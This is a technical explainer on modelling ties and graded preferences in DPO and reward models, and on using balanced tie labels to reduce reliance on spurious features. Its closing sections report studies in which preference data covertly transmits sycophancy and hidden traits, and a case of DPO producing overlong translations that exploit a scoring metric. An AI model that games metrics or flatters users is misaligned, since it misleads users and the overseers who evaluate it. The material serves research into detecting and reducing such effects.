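d + log [(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

| How often equal answers tie | Learned gap when d = 1 | When d = 2 | When d = 4 |
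|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (α = 0.5) | 0.94 | 1.91 | 3.88 |
| 50% (α = ln 3) | 0.77 | 1.61 | 3.51 |
| 80% (α = ln 9) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 2.56 |

For small gaps, the proportion lost is close to the square of the probability that two equally good answers tie. A tie probability of 50% removes about a quarter of the gap, but one of 24% removes only about 6%, so the bias is serious only if judges very often see no difference. The paper argues that the bias can be substantial in practice because most gaps are small. Across the ten reward models, 83.6% of pairs had an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94.

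Forcing judges to choose shrinks the estimated gap, while discarding ties enlarges it. At α = ln 3, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.77 if judges must choose and 1.47 if the developer drops their ties.

Neither error changes which answer has the higher reward, so with enough data, a biased model would rank pairs as well as an unbiased one. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor would also be harmless in RLHF, because it has the same effect as raising β. For example, shrinking every gap by a quarter is equivalent to raising β by a third. The remaining harm comes from small gaps shrinking by a larger share than big ones. Tuning β would therefore remove much of the bias, even without modelling ties.

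For datasets without tie labels, the paper proposes a correction that includes the bias in the loss. The loss then converts a reward gap of 1 to 0.77 when predicting a forced choice, so fitting the labels yields the right gap. The correction acts like ODPO's offset, but it depends on the reward model's current gap instead of a judge's score. At α = ln 3, the correction never exceeds 0.51.

The paper also uses open language models to label explicit ties in an existing preference dataset, then compares fine-tuning with the Bradley–Terry model and with the Rao–Kupper model. Rao–Kupper consistently did better. The paper lacked enough human tie labels, so the result shows that modelling ties helps when language models label them, which may not hold when people do.

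### Ties or degrees of preference?

A tie can be one grade on a scale that also includes "slightly better" and "much better". A simple way to train on such grades gives each one a target probability y, such as 0.5 for a tie, 0.75 for "slightly better" and 1 for "much better". The loss is

−y log σ(d) − (1 − y) log σ(−d)

and the weight of a pair is y − σ(d). A "slightly better" label then pushes the margin up while it is below 1.1 and pulls it down when it is above. The same loss works for a reward model, with d as the gap between its two rewards.

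The main advantage of graded labels over binary ones is that they are less noisy. If judges split evenly on a pair, the graded label gives it a weight of zero at d = 0, while a single judge's binary label gives it +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the judge. The variance of a single binary label is y(1 − y), which is 0.25 when judges split evenly, 0.19 when they split 75 to 25, and 0.05 at 95 to 5. Marking a tie therefore removes more noise than marking any other grade, and a three-option label may capture much of the benefit of a finer scale.

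This holds only if the grade matches how people would vote. When GPT-5 gave equal scores to two answers with different reference scores, a direct comparison still usually favoured the answer with the higher reference score. A target of 0.5 for such pairs would train a reward model to ignore differences that the judge could have reported. Letting the judge answer "slightly better" would have preserved them.

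Guo and colleagues' TODO experiments allow a rough comparison between ODPO, which uses the size of each score gap, and TODO, which applies the same fixed offset to all clear pairs. On tie-free UltraFeedback, ODPO's accuracy was 76.8%, and TODO's was between 77.2% and 77.7% for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. These results give no sign that using the degree of preference improved ranking. ODPO scored higher on MT-Bench, 5.95 against 5.44 to 5.85, but the differences are within the noise.

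Recording degrees of preference seemed to help in Amini and colleagues' film-review experiment, but part of the gain may have come from the low weight ODPO gave to close pairs. A tie label can also limit the influence of such pairs, without requiring a full rating scale.

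## Can ties help ordinary DPO if their labels are balanced?

Ties with balanced labels can make DPO much less dependent on misleading features, at least in small, controlled experiments. The developer labels each tied pair at random, or includes it once in each direction, and leaves the loss unchanged. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call this tie training. It raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model that chooses between hotels from 64% to 87% when the misleading features from training pointed to the wrong hotel. They have not yet tested it on natural preference data.

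### Why DPO learns spurious features

Suppose annotators prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers in their data also tend to be longer. Length then helps predict the winner, so DPO can lower its loss by favouring long answers, even if every label is correct.

Moya and colleagues analyse this with a log-linear policy, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. With one feature for quality and one spurious feature, the reward margin is

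d = w_q × Δq + w_s × Δs

Here Δq is the winner's quality minus the loser's, and Δs is the same difference for the spurious feature. The weights w_q and w_s are β times the change from the reference policy's weights. DPO is then logistic regression on Δq and Δs.

The analysis also assumes that margins stay small, so that a pair's weight, σ(−d), is close to 1/2 − d/4. For margins between −1 and 1, the error is below 0.02. Training settles when the weighted differences average to zero, which gives two equations:

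A × w_q + C × w_s = 2μ_q

C × w_q + B × w_s = 2μ_s

The winner's average leads are μ_q and μ_s, the average squares of Δq and Δs are A and B, and the average of their product is C. The solution for the spurious weight is

w_s = 2 × (A × μ_s − C × μ_q) / (AB − C²)

The invented cases below all have A = B = 1 and μ_q = 0.4.

| Average spurious lead μ_s | Correlation C | Weight on quality | Weight on spurious feature |
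|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the second row, winners are longer on average, so DPO rewards length from the first update, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. In the third row, winners are not longer than losers on average, but winners that are much better than their losers tend to be longer. DPO then puts too much weight on quality and partly offsets this with a penalty on length.

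Moya and colleagues prove that either a mean difference or a correlation "generically" produces a nonzero spurious weight, meaning that exceptions, such as the fourth row, form a negligible share of all possible means and correlations. But one exception matters in practice. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards that depend only on quality, and the policy's features capture quality exactly, then logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the true weights, including zero for length, however strongly length and quality are correlated. When Moya and colleagues simulated such labels, the spurious weights overshot the predicted value and then drifted down.

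The conclusion that unlimited data doesn't help therefore needs a further condition. It holds if the policy's features capture quality imperfectly, because length then adds information about which answer the annotator preferred. Stopping training early has a similar effect, since the first updates follow the average leads. Both are likely in language models, so the concern still applies in practice.

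A spurious weight is harmful only if the feature's relation to quality changes after training. In the second row, the spurious feature contributes 0.08 of the 0.40 average margin. If the correlation reverses, the feature subtracts 0.08 instead, and the average margin falls to 0.24. More data from the original source would make the estimates of the same weights more precise but would not remove the problem. The analysis also applies to reward models in RLHF, whose loss has the same form.

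### What a tie labelled both ways does

If a tied pair appears once in each direction, its total loss is

L_tie = −log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss with respect to d is

σ(d) − σ(−d) = tanh(d/2)

The slope is negative when d is below zero and positive when d is above zero, so the loss is lowest at d = 0, where it is 1.39. At d = 2 or d = −2, the loss is 2.25.

The two labels cancel only when the margin d is zero. At any other margin, DPO gives more weight to the label that disagrees with the policy. At d = 2, the label that agrees has a weight of 0.12 and the other has 0.88, so together they push the margin towards zero with a net weight of 0.76.

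The Rao–Kupper tie gradient also approaches this as the tie threshold α goes to zero. Its weight, σ(α − d) − σ(α + d), becomes −tanh(d/2), and the loss on clear pairs becomes DPO's. Ordinary DPO with ties labelled both ways therefore trains like TODO or DPO-RK with a very small threshold.

Giving a tied pair a single random label has, on average, half the effect of including the pair in both directions, but it adds noise, and the policy may memorise the label. Including both directions avoids these problems but requires a second training example.

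If two tied answers have equal quality, their margin is just w_s × Δs, so training can reduce it only by shrinking the spurious weight. When quality and the spurious feature are uncorrelated (C = 0), the fraction of the weight that remains is

(1 − t) × B / [(1 − t) × B + t × T]

where t is the tie ratio and T is the average squared spurious difference within tied pairs.

| Tie ratio | Spurious weight left if T = B | If T = 5B |
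|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 25% | 75% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

The weight on quality stays the same in all of these cases. A higher β would instead shrink the changes in both weights by the same proportion. Moya and colleagues simulated the T = 5B case with 30 random seeds, and the reductions matched the formula. With many correlated features, their proof also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the combined pull towards spurious features.

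Even a perfect set of ties can remove only the bias that DPO would add, because at d = 0 the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two answers. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model to flatter users, balanced ties will keep its flattery at that level.

### Accuracy when the correlations reverse

Moya and colleagues first tested whether the theory carries over to a small neural network that scores pairs of artificial examples. A random transformation mixed the quality and spurious features, so the network didn't receive them as separate inputs. The main test kept the spurious features' values but reversed their relation to quality.

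Trained on clear pairs alone, the network chose the better example only about 25% of the time, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was relying on the spurious features. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, although ties helped only in the larger training sets.

The set-up strongly encouraged the network to use the spurious features, because one of them was an unusually reliable predictor of the labels. Its noise level was 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the features that reflect quality. Ties reduced the network's reliance on the spurious features but did not eliminate it. Without ties, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted. With ties, the gap was about 45 points.

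The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each prompt described two hotels, and the model had to choose the one that suited the user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Seven other details, such as the street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect the right answer but were almost perfectly correlated with it in training.

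The experiment compared a model trained on 5,000 clear pairs with one trained on the same pairs plus ties, which made up 30% of the enlarged set. The hotels in each tie were almost equally good, and the label was random. In "strong-contrast" ties, one hotel had the most desirable spurious details and the other had the least desirable. In "weak-contrast" ties, the spurious details followed each hotel's quality, so they were also similar.

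| Training data | Correlations kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With weak-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them strong-contrast | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them strong-contrast | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With strong-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Each test had 2,000 pairs, so sampling error is about one point and cannot explain the gains. But the model trained with strong-contrast ties was still affected by the spurious details, since its three scores would otherwise be about equal. Oddly, it also scored higher with the correlations reversed than with them removed, which Moya and colleagues don't explain.

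A separate set of runs varied the tie ratio, with five random seeds at each setting. Accuracy under reversed correlations rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the pairs were ties. The first 10% of ties accounted for 11.4 points of that gain. The standard deviation across seeds also fell, from 2.9 points to 0.9.

### Is the gain just from extra data?

The models trained with ties also received more training, because a set with 30% ties contains about 2,100 ties on top of the 5,000 clear pairs.

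The neural-network results count against this explanation, because 64 times as many clear pairs brought no improvement, but they came from a different model on a different task. The comparison between kinds of tie is stronger evidence. Strong-contrast ties beat weak-contrast ties by 9.8 points under reversed correlations with the same number of pairs in both sets, so extra data can't account for that part of the gain.

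It could still account for some of the other 12.7 points, the difference between weak-contrast ties and no ties. Training Llama on about 7,100 clear pairs would be an easy way to test this.

### Choosing ties the policy gets wrong

A tie has no effect if the policy already gives both answers the same implicit reward, since tanh(0) = 0. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore keeps only the candidate ties with the largest margins in either direction, as measured by a model trained on clear pairs alone. It then trains a new model from the original starting point on the clear pairs and the selected ties.

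A large margin matters because it produces a larger gradient and suggests that the answers differ in features the policy relies on. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the clear pairs, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to d × tanh(d/2), where d is the margin. A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

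The paper also derives a more computationally intensive rule that estimates how each tie would change the policy's overall reliance on spurious features, including how the clear pairs would counteract that change. This rule did about as well as choosing by margin on the hotel task with Llama, but worse on a second task.

That second task used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The researchers inserted zero to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer, and in training the safe answer usually had more. They made each tie by pairing a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. For hotels, they paired a profile with a copy whose seven spurious details came from another hotel. All the training sets had 5,000 clear pairs, and the pool held 2,000 candidate ties. The table gives accuracy when the correlations are reversed.

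| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 largest-margin ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | About 82% |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | About 80% |

Without ties, Llama scored 30.5% on hotels and Qwen 12.7%. The Llama figures are averages over three random seeds, while the Qwen figures come from a single seed. Qwen's hotel accuracy is also erratic, falling from 55.7% to 46.0% as the number of selected ties rose from 300 to 400.

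These results are further evidence against the extra-data objection, because the two columns with 500 ties use the same amount of data. Accuracy under reversed correlations could also rise merely because the policy learned to prefer answers with fewer emojis, so the researchers added a test in which the spurious features carried no information. Llama scored 92.9% on hotels with 500 selected ties, compared with 85.7% with random ties and 73.4% with none.

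Selection saves less work than the table might suggest, because it requires a full DPO run before the final one. Using the whole pool also still gave the best accuracy. Selection would be most useful if checking ties were expensive, because a developer could score many unchecked candidates and ask people to check only the most promising.

That check would be essential with natural data. The policy should have a large margin on a pair when one answer really is much better, so choosing ties by margin would favour pairs mislabelled as ties. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers built every tie by changing a known spurious feature.

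Developers can't easily use the method to repair a finished model either. Continuing to train the existing hotel model with all 2,000 ties raised its accuracy under reversed correlations to 80.2%, but a model trained afresh reached 95.3%. The continued model also didn't become less sensitive to the spurious details. Its average squared margin on held-out ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, compared with 0.48 for the model trained afresh.

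### Why ties hurt in one set of experiments and helped in another

In Chen and colleagues' translation and summarisation experiments, ordinary DPO usually did slightly worse with ties in its training data. One difference from the balanced case is that, in translation, the output with the slightly higher automatic score was labelled the winner of a tied pair. If that metric slightly favours long translations, for example, the labelled winners will tend to be longer and DPO can learn to prefer length, a bias that balanced labels remove.

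The labels probably explain only part of the conflict. Reversing them on the summarisation ties barely changed the results, and the average margin on the translation ties stayed close to zero. These labels therefore had much the same effect as random ones.

The choice of test probably matters more. Chen and colleagues tested on the same kind of data they trained on, where spurious features still help to predict the score. Giving up such features can lower accuracy, as *Selective Tie Learning* also shows. When the correlations were kept, the full pool of ties lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% in a log-linear model and from 96.1% to 92.6% for Llama on emojis, but did not lower it on hotels.

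In one case in Chen and colleagues' data, ties reduced reliance on a spurious feature: at the lowest β, adding ties stopped DPO from producing very long translations that exploited the scoring metric.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, the two members of a tied pair differ only in the spurious feature. Two translations with similar scores may differ in many ways, including small differences in quality that the policy ought to learn. Balanced labels also pull the margins on those differences towards zero.

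Guo and colleagues came closest to testing balanced labels on natural ties when they used TODO with a threshold of 0.1, which is almost the same as DPO with ties labelled both ways. But adding ties changed its accuracy by no more than the noise, and both of their tests used familiar data. A better experiment would give the same natural ties one-way labels in some runs and balanced labels in others, then test the models on both familiar and shifted prompts.

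### Who decides that two answers are equal?

Training on ties requires someone to recognise when two answers are equally good, which may be as hard as labelling preferences correctly. If a labeller misses a subtle error in one answer and marks the pair as a tie, balanced labels teach the policy to ignore that error.

Ties still seem to help when the tied answers differ slightly in quality. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, such ties shrank the spurious weights and moved the weights on quality closer to their proper values. But the variance of the spurious differences was 50 times that of the quality differences. Natural ties may be much less exact, since most pairs that GPT-5 scored as equal in Landesberg's experiment did not tie in a direct comparison.

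Tie training could still help when careful judgements are available but expensive. Suppose a quick judge labels most of the data, and a slower, more accurate judge confirms the ties. Pairs that the slow judge rates as equal but the quick judge does not would train the policy to ignore features that mislead only the quick judge. The policy would still rely on features that mislead both. This use is plausible, but the hotel and emoji experiments do not test it, because the researchers knew the right answers.

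Tie training works simply by weakening the correlation in the dataset, which is another objection to it. A developer could weaken the correlation more directly with pairs in which the better answer has less of the spurious feature, and these pairs also teach the policy about quality. At a spurious margin of 4, one such pair pushes against the feature with a weight of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a tie labelled both ways, which takes two training examples.

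However, direct pairs require the developer to know which feature to target, and too many such pairs can make the policy averse to that feature. A tie stops changing d once d reaches 0, and it can reduce the weight on a feature that nobody has identified, provided the two answers differ in that feature.

That last condition is hard to meet, because there are some spurious features a reader can't see. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a preference dataset with no obvious examples of a model giving way when a user challenges its answer. DPO on this data still made models more likely to give way. The effect depended on which models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, and the evidence suggests that many pairs each carry a small part of the signal.

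Other work supports this. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes student models that acquire a teacher model's bias from data in which people and a language-model judge can find little trace of it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a small model to select, from 740,000 preference pairs, the 25,000 most likely to transmit sycophancy. DPO on these pairs made the small model and four unrelated models more sycophantic.

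These findings don't undermine balanced labels, though they limit how well anyone can certify a tie. If one answer in a tied pair has a hidden trait, labelling the pair both ways favours neither answer, so the policy can't learn to adopt the trait from that pair. It could learn to do so if the labels always favoured the same model's answers.

Removing a trait that the model has already learned from the clear pairs is harder. Ties made by editing emojis or hotel details would not help, because both answers would contain the same hidden trace. It might be better to pair equally good answers from the two models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers, since these should differ in the same hidden ways as the clear pairs. If the signal is as diffuse as it appears, this might take many ties, and nobody could tell by reading them whether they covered the trait.
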